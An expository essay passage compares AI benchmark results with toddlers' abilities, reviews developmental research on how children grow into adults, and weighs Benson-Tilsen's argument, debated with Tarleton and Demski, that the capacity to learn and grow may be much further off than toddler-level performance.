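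A more mundane explanation fits the events of 2025 and 2026 at least as well. Developers have made the fastest progress where data is plentiful and a computer can check the answer. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, and a program can score millions of attempts at it in a day. Hardly anyone has written down how tightly to hold a banana, and a robot has to learn that by handling real ones. Walking, once a standard example of Moravec's paradox, became much easier when good simulators let robots practise cheaply. Puzzles about pictures followed in 2026. If this explanation is right, the remaining toddler skills are late mainly because practising them is slow and expensive, and developers don't need a new theory of the mind to produce them. That gives the brute-force side some reason for optimism, though developers would still have to find a way to get the data.

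### What a failed or passed test shows

A machine can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it didn't receive the picture or video properly, or because the format was unfair. Two-year-olds would score zero on a written exam about hidden objects because they can't read, even though they know that hidden toys still exist. To avoid this problem, developmental psychologists spent decades inventing methods that don't depend on reading, talking or reaching.

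Methods for comparing machines fairly with people are still at an early stage. In IntPhys 2, people first watched ten ordinary clips to get used to the style, then rated each new clip on a four-point scale, and the researchers took the majority view of three people. The general-purpose models couldn't handle ten videos at once, so they got one clip, with only some of its frames, and a yes-or-no question. Bordes and colleagues tried different numbers of frames and different wordings, and reported the models' best runs to compensate for these disadvantages. People scored 96% and the models scored below 60%. The difference in format probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it may well explain some of it.

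The best way to find out why a model fails a task is to change one thing and test again. If better images raise the score, as they did for fine details in BabyVision, the model already had at least part of the ability. If it still fails with clear pictures, a simple format, a hint about the concept and plenty of time, it most likely can't do the task.

A passed test deserves just as much suspicion. The BabyVision researchers found their pictures on the internet, so the models' training data may have included them. They released the questions in January 2026, and made another 1,400 training examples in the same way for a separate experiment. Training a model on thousands of similar puzzles would raise its score without breaking any rule. None of this shows that the models in Kimi's comparison had an unfair advantage, but people outside the companies can't rule it out.

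It's fair for an AI system to practice a task, since two-year-olds also get better at shape puzzles by playing with them. But when a child solves one, we can be fairly confident that she could also fit a lid on a saucepan. A machine's success can carry over far less well to similar tasks. V-JEPA was nearly perfect on the original IntPhys but close to chance on IntPhys 2, which tests much the same principles in more realistic scenes.

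To check for shallow success, Li and colleagues altered the pictures for 45 of their questions so that the same question had the opposite answer. For example, a straight bridge looks narrower in the distance, and a model may have learned to answer "it's the same width all along" out of habit. It would then give the same answer for a bridge that really does narrow. People did about equally well on both versions, but almost none of the models did. GPT-4o was among those that did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered ones. Bordes and colleagues withheld the answers to 344 of their clips so that nobody could train on them.

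### Whether machines have reached a two-year-old's level

Machines have reached toddler-level performance on many tests, and on some they passed it years ago. This is clearest for words and grammar. They have very likely also reached it on puzzles about still pictures, where Gemini 3 Pro was already ahead of three-year-olds in January 2026 and later models have come close to adults. Whether they match toddlers at judging if events in a video are physically possible depends on the scenes, and nobody has tested two-year-olds on the harder ones. Robots can match or beat toddlers at particular physical tasks they have trained for.

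No system has shown a toddler's range of abilities. The models that talk best have no bodies, and the robots that perform best in unfamiliar homes do only a limited set of chores on request. A developer could use one of the best language models to control one of the best robots, and several companies are trying something similar. The combined system would still have to handle objects that were new to it, at a toddler's speed, and notice without being told that someone had dropped a peg. The results published in 2025 don't come close to that, although they improved quickly during the year.

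None of these tests could have identified a toddler-level learner, because each measures only what a system can do when tested. Most of the models had fixed parameters, so answering a thousand BabyVision questions would not have improved their vision. A two-year-old who failed to find the ball behind the four doors would probably be able to find it a year later through ordinary development.

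## What enables a two-year-old to become an adult

Learners with similar early abilities can develop very differently. At two, a child and a young chimpanzee are about equally good at tasks such as tracking hidden food and comparing amounts. Fifteen years later, only the human can read, do algebra and plan a career. Developmental scientists have several ideas about why.

### Apes and children with similar scores

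For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as working out which cup held a reward from the sound of it rattling. The other six were about dealing with people, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the average share of correct responses, including for a few individual tasks.

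| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking an object moved out of sight | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

If people were more intelligent than apes in general, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues instead favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people have evolved special skills for learning from each other, and that these skills appear early and help children acquire most of the other abilities that apes lack. But the children also did better on three physical tasks that required them to judge a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that people's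 special skill may be reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared children near the start of their development with apes that had completed much of theirs. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber et al., 2014) made a fairer comparison between 48 children aged two to four and a similar number of same-aged chimpanzees and bonobos. On physical tasks, the two groups performed about equally at two, but by four the children were ahead and the apes still performed as they had at two. On social tasks, the children were already ahead at two, and their lead grew.

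Nobody could have predicted such different futures from the physical scores at age two, but the social scores already differed a great deal. The comparison shows that similar scores at one age can be followed by very different development. It also suggests that better-chosen tests might reveal the difference early.

### The chimpanzee raised with a boy

Upbringing might explain some of the gap. The American psychologist Winthrop Kellogg wanted to know how human a chimpanzee could become in a human home. In June 1931, he and his wife Luella took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, to live with their ten-month-old son Donald. *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin* (Benjamin and Bruce, 1982) reports that the couple worked on the experiment twelve hours a day, every day, for nine months. They treated the two infants alike and tested them daily.

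Gua was often the quicker learner. In *The Ape and the Child* (1933), the Kelloggs describe a task in which each infant used a hoe to get a piece of apple from behind a screen. When the apple lay to one side of the blade, pulling the hoe straight back missed it. After 200 attempts, Gua had succeeded nine times and Donald seven, so the experimenters began guiding their hands on every fifth attempt. Gua reached the target of four unaided successes out of five at trial 265, and Donald reached it at trial 337. By the end, both could get the apple from almost anywhere within reach of the hoe.

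Gua also seemed to have the better memory. When someone left the room through one of two doors, she chose the right door half an hour later in seven trials out of ten. Donald chose correctly in nine out of ten after five minutes, but in only about half after ten minutes. However, someone guessing would get at least seven out of ten about one time in six.

Isegoria's *Ape and Child* (2006), a blog post about the Kelloggs' experiment, says that Gua responded to more words than Donald at first, but that he overtook her about halfway through. Gua never learned to say a word, nor did she babble as human babies do. Donald was the more versatile imitator, and at 14 months he began copying the bark Gua made for food. At 19 months he was using only three words, far fewer than most children of that age. Benjamin and Bruce suggest that this may be why the Kelloggs ended the experiment, though the couple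 never gave a reason.

The experiment involved one chimpanzee and one boy, and Gua had spent her first months elsewhere. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to upbringing.

Larger studies haven't settled that question either. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that researchers compare European children with captive apes that have had no experience of European ways of interacting. Wobber et al. found that orphaned apes did about as well as mother-raised apes, but neither group grew up as children do. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023) found in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* that the conditions in which apes developed help predict their performance.

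The tests may also miss important differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave Herrmann's tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much as the apes had. A child and a chimpanzee with the same score on the physical tasks may therefore understand the physical world quite differently. That would make their equal scores less surprising, and it's another reason not to predict a learner's future from such a score.

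### Exploration

Children choose much of what they learn about. Laura Schulz, quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, points out that nobody has ever told a toddler to put clothes pegs on a cat, yet toddlers do things like that every day. They set themselves odd goals and so run into problems that no adult would have planned for them.

Surprise helps direct this exploration. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed either to pass through a wall or to float. The babies then preferred it to a new toy. Those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on the table, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. They seemed to be testing the property that had surprised them.

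Older children also investigate when they can't tell what causes what. In 2007, Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. If an adult always pressed both levers together, the children couldn't know which lever worked which toy, and they tended to keep playing with that box rather than a new one. Children who had seen each lever pressed separately preferred the new box.

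Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks evolution gave people a long childhood partly so that they could try unlikely ideas. Children can do this because someone else feeds them, whereas adults have to get things done and so mostly rely on what usually works. In 2014 Gopnik and colleagues showed four- and five-year-olds and university students a machine that turned on only when certain blocks were placed on it together. The children were better at working out that it needed a combination. The students tended to assume that a single block was enough.

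Exploration can't be the whole explanation, because young chimpanzees are curious too. In Herrmann and colleagues' study, the apes approached new objects and people more readily than the children did. The human advantage must lie at least partly in what children do with what they find by exploring.

### How children come to understand counting

Children also acquire concepts that they seem unable to form at first. The best-known example is the concept of whole numbers, which Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, examined in detail in her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts*.

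Babies can represent quantities in two ways, both of which Carey counts as core knowledge. They have an approximate sense of amount, which lets six-month-olds distinguish 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. They can also keep track of up to about three separate objects. Neither system can represent exactly seven, because seven is too many objects to track and too close to eight for the approximate sense to tell them apart. Carey thinks children learn to represent exact numbers like seven as follows.

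1. At about two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as a rhyme. Asked for three toys, she grabs a handful.
2. She learns what "one" means, and gives one toy when asked for one. Some months later she learns "two", and then "three".
3. She notices a parallel. The next word in the list goes with a set that has one more thing in it.
4. She extends the parallel to the rest of the list, and can now use counting to give five toys or seven. Most children reach this point at between three and four.

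The memorised list is essential to this account because it gives the child ordered symbols before she knows what they mean. She fills in the meanings later. Carey calls this process *bootstrapping*.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept this way. To learn that "seven" means seven, he thought, the child must first consider that possibility, which requires already having the concept. Carey answers that the child starts with a symbol that has almost no meaning and gives it one by relating it to other symbols and to sets of things. Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the parallel in step 3 fits the small numbers the child knows, but she can't work out from it how the list continues. It could start again after some number, as the hours on a clock do. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson and colleagues found that many children who can count out sets correctly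 still don't know that adding one thing to a set always takes them to the next number. Children may therefore first learn counting as a procedure and understand it only later.

Children appear to need the list of number words. The Pirahã, a people in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Pirahã adults could match a row of objects when they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were.

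Knowing the list of numbers isn't enough for a chimpanzee to work out what each one means. Ai, a chimpanzee in Japan, learned to use the numerals up to nine, but each new one took about as much training as the one before. A child who understands "four" soon understands all the other numbers she can recite.

### Learning from other people

Children learn the number words from adults, along with nearly everything else in their culture. Michael Tomasello, a co-author of both studies of apes and children, has argued since the 1990s that this learning from adults is mainly what sets human development apart. By about their first birthday, babies can attend to something together with an adult, aware that both are attending to it, which gives them a good chance of working out what the adult's words refer to. Because children learn from adults, each generation can start from what earlier ones discovered,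 a process Tomasello compares to a ratchet.

Children acquire some of the necessary skills much sooner than apes do. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation*, babies can follow another person's gaze by six months and can follow it around a barrier by 12 months. Chimpanzees can follow a gaze by 13 months and can follow it around a barrier when they are between two and three years old.

Children also copy more exactly than chimpanzees do. Tomasello (2018) recalls an early conclusion that children imitate what someone does, whereas chimpanzees reproduce the result in their own way. He adds that later work has softened this conclusion. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and the chimpanzees could see that those steps were useless, they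 mostly skipped them, but the children still copied them. Copying exactly didn't help with the box, but it's a sensible policy for a child, who has to learn to wash her hands before anyone can explain germs to her.

The advantage builds up in groups. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which required solving the one before. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage, even after 30 hours. Many of the three- and four-year-olds reached it much faster, and those who did best had usually had help. The children told each other what to do, copied each other and shared their rewards.

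In *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, Kliesch (2025) traces this reliance on others to babies' slow physical development. Moore (2025) summarises the idea in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*: a curious young chimpanzee can go and look at things, while a human baby, who understands a good deal before she can move around, has to watch her carers deal with them. The habit of learning through people then persists. The idea is hard to test because nobody can raise a chimpanzee as helpless as a human baby.

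### Brain maturation and sensitive periods

A two-year-old's brain will keep insulating its long fibres and removing little-used synapses for many years, and parts of the frontal lobes don't mature until the twenties. Over the same period, the number of digits a person can repeat in order rises from about two to about seven. Practice and better strategies account for some of that rise, but probably not all.

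During a *sensitive period*, a particular kind of experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect on the brain. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one of a kitten's eyes for its first few months. After they reopened it, very few cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kitten was nearly blind in it. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long did not cause this damage.

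The brain controls these periods chemically. Takao Hensch and colleagues found that in mice, the period for vision can't begin until certain inhibitory signals in the cortex are strong enough. They could start it early with a drug that strengthens those signals. Later, a mesh of molecules forms around some neurons and helps end the period. When Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved this mesh in adult rats in 2002, closing one eye affected the animals' brains again. So adult brains keep some of their early ability to change, but something normally holds it back.

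Language also depends on early experience. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues reported in 2002 that deaf adults who had almost no language in early childhood were much worse at American Sign Language, even after many years of using it, than people who had learned a spoken language before losing their hearing. An early language, whether spoken or signed, made it easier to learn another later.

The strongest evidence about general development comes from Romania, where Charles Nelson and colleagues studied 136 young children living in institutions and randomly assigned half to foster families. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay and 109 for local children who had always lived with their families. Children who moved before they were two tended to do better than those who moved later. A two-year-old's capacity to grow therefore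 depends on getting the right experience, some of it at the right time.

### Valiant's educability

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, has tried to define exactly what makes people so teachable. In Valiant (2024), *The Parameters of Educability*, he proposes that a system is *educable* if it can do three things:

- learn from experience, by generalising from examples;
- learn from instruction, by taking in an explicit rule or recipe and applying it later; and
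- combine what it has learned in either way, possibly years apart, and apply the result to a new situation.

For example, a child may have learned from experience that glass breaks when it falls. If her grandmother tells her that a vase is glass, she can work out that she shouldn't knock it over, even though she has never seen a vase break and nobody has warned her about this one.

Valiant bases the definition of learning from experience on his own earlier theory, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner sees examples and has to find a rule that will usually be right about new ones. In a simple case, the learner knows that the true rule is one of |H| possible rules and chooses any that fits all the examples so far. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule that is wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, it is enough to see

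m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a million possible rules, a 99% chance of success and an error rate of 5%, this comes to (13.8 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 370 examples.

A teacher can be far more efficient. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out the exact rule from a million candidates, since 2²⁰ is about a million. But the learner must be able to understand the instruction, so a two-year-old needs to learn some language before most teaching can begin.

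Valiant's system combines knowledge in what he calls the Mind's Eye, a kind of working memory. It represents a scene as a small number of tokens with labels such as "dog", "green" or "inside", and learned rules update the scene to predict what comes next. The system can also invent labels. It might combine two that often occur together, or define an elephant as a thing that has a tusk as a part. It can then use the new label like any other, so concepts can build on each other. But the new labels are all combinations of existing ones, and Fodor would say they aren't truly new.

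Valiant claims that the three abilities together distinguish people from other living species, and that no two of them would be enough. In his view, current AI systems essentially have only the first. That seems too strict, because a language model can follow a recipe that a user has just typed in and combine it with what it learned in training. But it can do this only within that conversation, and Valiant's definition requires it to apply the recipe from then on.

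An educable system is also easy to mislead, because it can't check most of what it is told. But children get better at choosing whom to learn from as they grow. Valiant describes experiments in which two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Up to about age three, children believe the adult they know better, even if that person has misnamed things before. By five, they prefer a stranger who has been more accurate.

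Valiant's definition is useful because it treats growth as a set of abilities that someone could try to build. But he deliberately leaves out vision, movement and emotion, since other animals have them too. This excludes a child's drives, and without them an educable system might do nothing until someone taught it something. The definition also doesn't mention how the brain changes as it matures.

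### Stages or continuous learning

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who did most to found the study of children's thinking, divided development into four stages. Until about two, children understand the world through perception and action. From two to seven, they can use words and images to think about things that aren't present, but their reasoning is unreliable. From seven to about eleven, they reason logically about concrete things, and after that about abstract possibilities. In his best-known test, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one. Most children under seven say there is now more water, while older children find it obvious that the amount hasn't changed.

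If Piaget was right, a two-year-old still has to go through two major reorganisations of her thinking, but she doesn't need a new way of learning for either. He held that children of every age learn by fitting new experiences into the ideas they already have and by changing those ideas when the experiences won't fit. In his view, a child reaches a new stage by applying this same process to more developed ideas.

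Later research has made the stages look much less distinct. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson showed children aged four to six two equal rows of counters. When an adult spread one row out, most of the children said it now had more. When a "naughty teddy" messed up the row, most said the two rows still had the same number. The adult's deliberate action apparently led many of them to think something important had changed.

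Robert Siegler recorded individual children as they solved hundreds of problems and found that they used several methods during the same period, rather than switching abruptly from one to the next. A five-year-old may count on her fingers for one sum, remember the answer to the next and guess the third. As she gets older, she uses the better methods more often, but she stops using the worse ones only gradually.

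Even a sudden change in ability doesn't require a change in how someone learns. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a program that learned the meanings of number words from examples. It was biased toward simple meanings that fitted the examples. Using the same learning method throughout, it learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then switched quite abruptly to a counting rule that covered the whole list of number words, much as children do. However, the researchers had given it the pieces needed to express such a rule, and Carey's main question is where a child gets them.

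Some of Piaget's successors, including Robbie Case, thought that maturation limits what children can learn. On this view, if a child can keep only two things in mind and a problem requires her to relate four, more experience with such problems won't help much until her working memory has grown. Her genes provided from the start for this growth between two and seven, and it doesn't come from learning.

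If Siegler is closer to the truth, a two-year-old already has most of what she needs in order to learn, and growing up takes so long largely because there is so much to learn. A copy of her brain that could learn but never mature would get quite far. If Case is right, the copy would go on learning new words and facts for years but would stall on any problem with too many parts to keep in mind at once.

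## The argument that the capacity to grow is much further away

A machine that matched a two-year-old in every respect, including the way she learns, would have most of what a child needs to grow up. So people who think the capacity to grow is much further away than a toddler's abilities must be thinking of a machine that falls short of this match. Their argument needs four premises, which fill out steps G2 to G4.

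1. A system's level of ability is separable from its capacity to grow.
2. Brute force can produce a two-year-old's level of ability without that capacity.
3. The capacity to grow depends on ideas about learning that nobody has had yet.
4. Ideas of that kind come slowly.

Premise 1 is almost true by definition. Premise 2 allows that brute force might sometimes produce the capacity too, so premise 3 has to rule that out. The conclusion also depends on the toddler-level machine arriving fairly soon. If developers take forty years to build a machine that can use a spoon and climb stairs, someone may find the missing ideas before then.

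### A state and a rule for changing it

A small model makes premise 1 exact. It describes a system by its present state, which covers everything the system knows and can do, and by a rule for changing that state in response to experience:

sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, xₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, xₜ is what the system experiences at that time, and U is the rule. A short test asks a question q and records the answer, which depends only on the state:

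answer = f(sₜ, q)

The rule doesn't appear in the second formula, so two systems in the same state will give the same answers to every question, even if one of them will never learn anything again. The frozen copy of a child's brain is the extreme case. It has the child's state, but its rule is U(s, x) = s, which never changes the state.

For a less extreme case, suppose that a system's number of skills is enough to summarise its state. Systems A and B both have 300 skills at age two. Each year, A gains half the difference between its total and a ceiling of 600, while B's total grows by half.

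A: sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + ½(600 − sₜ)

B: sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + ½sₜ

| Age | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 300 |
| 3 | 450 | 450 |
| 4 | 525 | 675 |
| 6 | 581 | 1,519 |
| 10 | 599 | 7,689 |
| 18 | 600 | about 197,000 |

No child's skills grow by half every year until eighteen, but the early rows show a realistic problem. An examiner who tested the systems at two and again at three would find the same scores and the same progress, and would have to test them again at four to see any difference.

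Extra computation can help A without giving it B's rule. Running A ten times as fast gets it to 600 sooner, and building a bigger version might raise its ceiling to 700.

In real learners, the state and the learning rule are harder to separate. A child who learns to read has changed her state, and from then on she also learns faster. B is like this in a crude way, since its rule stays fixed but uses whatever the state contains.

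Test scores still provide some evidence about the learning rule, because they can be compared with the experience that produced them. A vocabulary of 300 words after 8,000 waking hours is evidence of how a child learns, but the same vocabulary is much weaker evidence about a model that has read trillions of words. Parents can also rely on the example of other children who had similar scores at two and grew up, which nobody has yet seen a machine do.

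### Benson-Tilsen's account of what is missing

The fullest case for premise 3 is in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk as TsviBT. He asks when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), not an artificial toddler. He uses AGI to mean something that could affect the world as humanity has, by working out how to work things out, which is close to the capacity to grow.

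In a 2025 comment on the essay, he guesses that practically all children have all or nearly all of human intelligence, and that adults underestimate how much a child does to construct her world. If so, comparing brilliant adults with ordinary ones won't reveal much about what makes people intelligent.

Benson-Tilsen discusses how children learn concepts in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski, one of the people Kruel had interviewed. He says, for example, that a child forms the concept of a chair largely by herself, rather than copying it from adults, and then attaches the word "chair" to it. Benson-Tilsen calls this getting an idea *originarily*, meaning that the learner is the source of her own grasp of the idea, even if other people already have it. He thinks children use roughly the same mechanism as discoverers, but apply it to things that other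 people found long ago.

Some evidence supports this part of his view. In 1993 Paul Quinn and colleagues showed babies of three and four months pictures of several cats. The babies then looked longer at a dog than at a new cat, so they had formed some kind of category long before they knew a word for it. Counting is harder to reconcile with his view. A child works out for herself what the number words mean, but according to Carey she couldn't do it if adults hadn't taught her the list of words. Much of the power of a child's concepts may come from this mixture of copying and working things out.

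Benson-Tilsen argues that language models have fixed, partial concepts. A model can combine these concepts in new ways, within limits, but the concepts don't grow or change to fit a new context. More training gives the model more partial concepts, mostly ones that were already in its data. He would expect the same of a model that never stopped training, if it kept learning the way models do today. On this view, letting a model's parameters change after release would not be enough to make it grow.

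He thinks impressive performance misleads people about this. When someone talks sensibly about a branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that she has a feel for its objects and would recognise them elsewhere. The inference fails for language models because developers have optimised them for tasks that are short, easy to score and common in the data. He compares them to search engines, which can produce excellent poetry after a few keystrokes. Someone who didn't know that people had written the pages would think this was a huge advance in machine understanding.

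He thinks people rightly concluded from language models that developers had built something surprisingly general, but should also have concluded that the tasks these models perform require less general intelligence than everyone had supposed. His argument is a good reason to be careful about inferring a capacity from a score, but it doesn't show that the capacity is absent.

### Why brute force might produce the abilities alone

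Benson-Tilsen also offers a reason to expect premise 2 to hold. Evolution selected genes by how animals fared over their whole lives, so a change to the brain that helps only after twenty years of growing up can still spread. Developers get most of their feedback from short tasks, and they test new designs in small training runs before paying for large ones. So they tend to improve abilities that show up quickly, and the capacity to grow from age two to age twenty does not show up quickly.

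One remedy would be to run something like evolution on computers, with enough processing power to reward long-term development. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would eventually work, but he expects most early attempts to produce nothing interesting, and he suspects that the shortcuts people take to save computation would often rule out the routes that mattered. Evolution also seems to need many sequential steps, which extra processors can't run in parallel.

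Tasks, he says, range from short, common ones with clear feedback to long, unusual ones where it is hard to tell how well you are doing. People practise the short ones in ways that prepare them for the long ones. He expects AI systems to advance from short tasks towards long ones too, but at any given time more brute-force computation will extend their limit only "a little bit", and it won't do much to help them keep extending it. In the numerical example, this is like raising A's ceiling from 600 to 700.

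"A little bit" may already be wrong for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time at certain software jobs that would take a person years or even decades. These jobs need little new thinking, and their results are easy to check. At 90% reliability, the forecast is only for jobs that would take a person hours or days. If the forecast is right, the length of a task is a poor measure of what the systems lack, and Benson-Tilsen's distinction would have to rest on unclear feedback and the need for new ideas.

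### Tarleton's reply

In a 2025 comment on the essay, Nick Tarleton agreed that fixed, partial concepts probably keep language models from being AGI, but he didn't see why overcoming this should take decades of new ideas. He thought a clever way of training a model continuously might be enough. Even if the model learned less efficiently than a person, it might still do the same things with "a feasible amount of brute force".

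Benson-Tilsen answered that his main point is about evidence rather than the cost of poor sample efficiency. He argues that because the machine needs so much data, we lack good evidence that it has the algorithms that let people both learn quickly and come up with new ideas. But he doesn't rest his whole case on this, and he denies that needing a lot of data is strong evidence that AGI is far off.

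In the model of states and rules, the disagreement can be framed as whether today's methods are more like system A or a very inefficient version of system B. Suppose they are like B but gain only 0.05% on their existing skills from a year's worth of experience. If developers give such a system a thousand years' worth of experience every year, its skills grow by about 65% a year, slightly faster than B's, because the gains compound. In that case Tarleton is right and brute force is enough. If today's methods are more like system A, the same amount of experience takes the system to its ceiling almost at once, and it improves no further.

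Benson-Tilsen suggests one sign that could distinguish these. A system close to AGI should probably show jumps in sample efficiency in particular areas. For example, it might begin to invent interesting mathematics from little or no data, where earlier systems needed huge amounts. He adds that there is no guarantee that anyone would see such a jump in time.

Later that year Tarleton argued more generally that training has already produced far more structure inside networks than their designers understood or put there. He saw no way to set a strong lower limit on how much more powerful a learning process would have to be, and results so far suggested that the gap was smaller than he would have guessed. Benson-Tilsen replied that this structure is narrower than it looks. In his view, language models explore only a poor region of the possible structures, and AlphaZero, a program that mastered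 chess and Go by playing itself, would contain few interesting mathematical concepts.

Human text doesn't directly reveal how people think, either. Benson-Tilsen compared learning it from text to working out the inside of a metal-casting machine from commodity prices, which may be possible in principle but is a bad way to do it. He agreed with Tarleton that nobody knows how much is still missing.

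### Looking for concepts that a model has formed itself

If premise 3 is true, there should be something that current methods can't do. In 2023 Benson-Tilsen proposed an experiment to look for it. Researchers would remove everything about angular momentum from a language model's training text, but leave in ordinary momentum and rotation. After training the model, they would give it some examples and time to think, then ask it questions about angular momentum. This concept would be new to the model, unlike "red and smaller than a microwave", which only combines ideas it already has.

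Two years later Tarleton said he would be surprised if a reasoning model of the near future failed. He expected that a model given several suitable problems would notice that one quantity, r × p (the cross product of position and momentum), kept turning up, and would then use it. Benson-Tilsen admitted that he wouldn't be very surprised either, and called his own example confused because it wasn't clear what to remove. Mathematicians set out the cross product explicitly long after they had studied angular momentum in detail. Leaving it in gives the model part of the answer, but taking it out removes much more than one concept.

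Nobody has to run the experiment to see that it can't now support premise 3, since both men expect the model might pass. It also shows how hard the premise is to test. In another comment, Benson-Tilsen named three things he did not expect language models to do soon:

- invent many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own;
- do insightful science without help;
- match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data.

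The first of these now looks less safe. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, which measures AI abilities, reports a clear change in the pace of mathematical discovery. Faster discovery needn't include new concepts of the kind he had in mind, but it would be unwise to rest the growth argument on the claim that machines contribute nothing original to mathematics.

Demski thinks models were already slightly creative in 2025. He cites research by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code, which had appeared nowhere in that training. Benson-Tilsen thinks the models only attached a new label to things they could already represent, as a child attaches the word "chair" to a concept she already has. He thinks the important step comes before this labeling.

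Demski worries that critics can always give this kind of answer, because whatever a model does, they can say afterwards that it wasn't really creative and redefine creativity as something machines can't yet do. He prefers to treat creativity as several abilities that come in degrees, such as combining known ideas usefully and forming new ones while working on an unfamiliar problem. He expects larger models to be significantly better at combining ideas, but thinks that forming new ones will improve a little with size and much more with deliberate innovation.

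Demski was much more optimistic than Benson-Tilsen, but he was relying on researchers to find new methods. He estimated that computation for the largest training runs would grow 568-fold in five years, but said he would put the chance of superhuman AI by 2030 at no more than 10% if nothing else changed.

### Fixing failures one at a time

Perhaps the missing ideas don't have to be deep. Demski describes AI research as a game of whack-a-mole, in which someone points out a failure, researchers find a way round it, and someone points out another. Mateusz Bagiński, who took part in a related discussion, thought this counted against forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. He argued that if new failures keep appearing, people should expect more that nobody has noticed, and that only a systematic understanding of intelligence would deal with them all.

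Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like. Fixing problems one at a time is dangerous for safety, where the first missed problem might be fatal, but a failed attempt to improve a model wastes only time and money. Researchers can therefore keep fixing problems until none are left.

Bagiński answered that the failures may all have one underlying cause. If so, fixing a hundred of them might leave that cause untouched, and another would still appear. Demski thought researchers could discover the cause by studying the pattern of failures, and would get better at fixing them as their AI tools improved.

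Suppose developers find that a household robot can't open an unfamiliar drawer, and they change its state from outside by training it on more drawers. If they do this for every failure, the robot may end up with every ability on a list of what two-year-olds can do, but it will still need its developers to add the next one. A child also gets a lot of help from other people, but nobody has to adjust her brain directly whenever she meets a new kind of drawer. Fixing failures one at a time is therefore a plausible way to reach toddler-level performance, but it will produce a toddler-level learner only if one of the fixes changes how the system learns.

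### How many ideas are missing

Benson-Tilsen sums up his position in five steps.

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge. Before looking at the evidence, then, we should think general intelligence is probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
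4. So we should be fairly uncertain when general intelligence will arrive.
5. Being uncertain means spreading our expectations over a long period.

Demski objects to the second step. He argues that although bridges don't assemble themselves, they aren't necessarily far off in a world full of people trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the effort makes success more likely, but replies that to predict success within a few years, you would still need to know what the first bridge requires and how much of that people have worked out.

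The five-step argument is a good reply to a confident forecast of a short timeline, but it doesn't show that the capacity to grow is *much further away*. It supports uncertainty, and someone that uncertain should allow some chance that the capacity will arrive soon. Benson-Tilsen does, and says he has almost no idea how much more understanding is needed.

The expected wait depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen's essay mentions the Erlang distribution, which describes how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. If ideas arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the average wait for k of them is k/λ years. Suppose one suitable idea turns up every ten years on average. If only one is missing, the average wait is ten years, and the chance of getting it within five is about 39%. If five are missing, the average wait is fifty years, and the chance of getting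 them all within five is about one in 6,000. Nobody currently knows which case is closer to the truth.

Max H, another commenter on the essay, argues that there can't be very many separate, extremely hard problems, because evolution solved all the problems involved by inefficient trial and error. Progress in language models also suggests that some of them have already been solved. The argument is reasonable, but evolution had hundreds of millions of years, and there could easily be five such problems.

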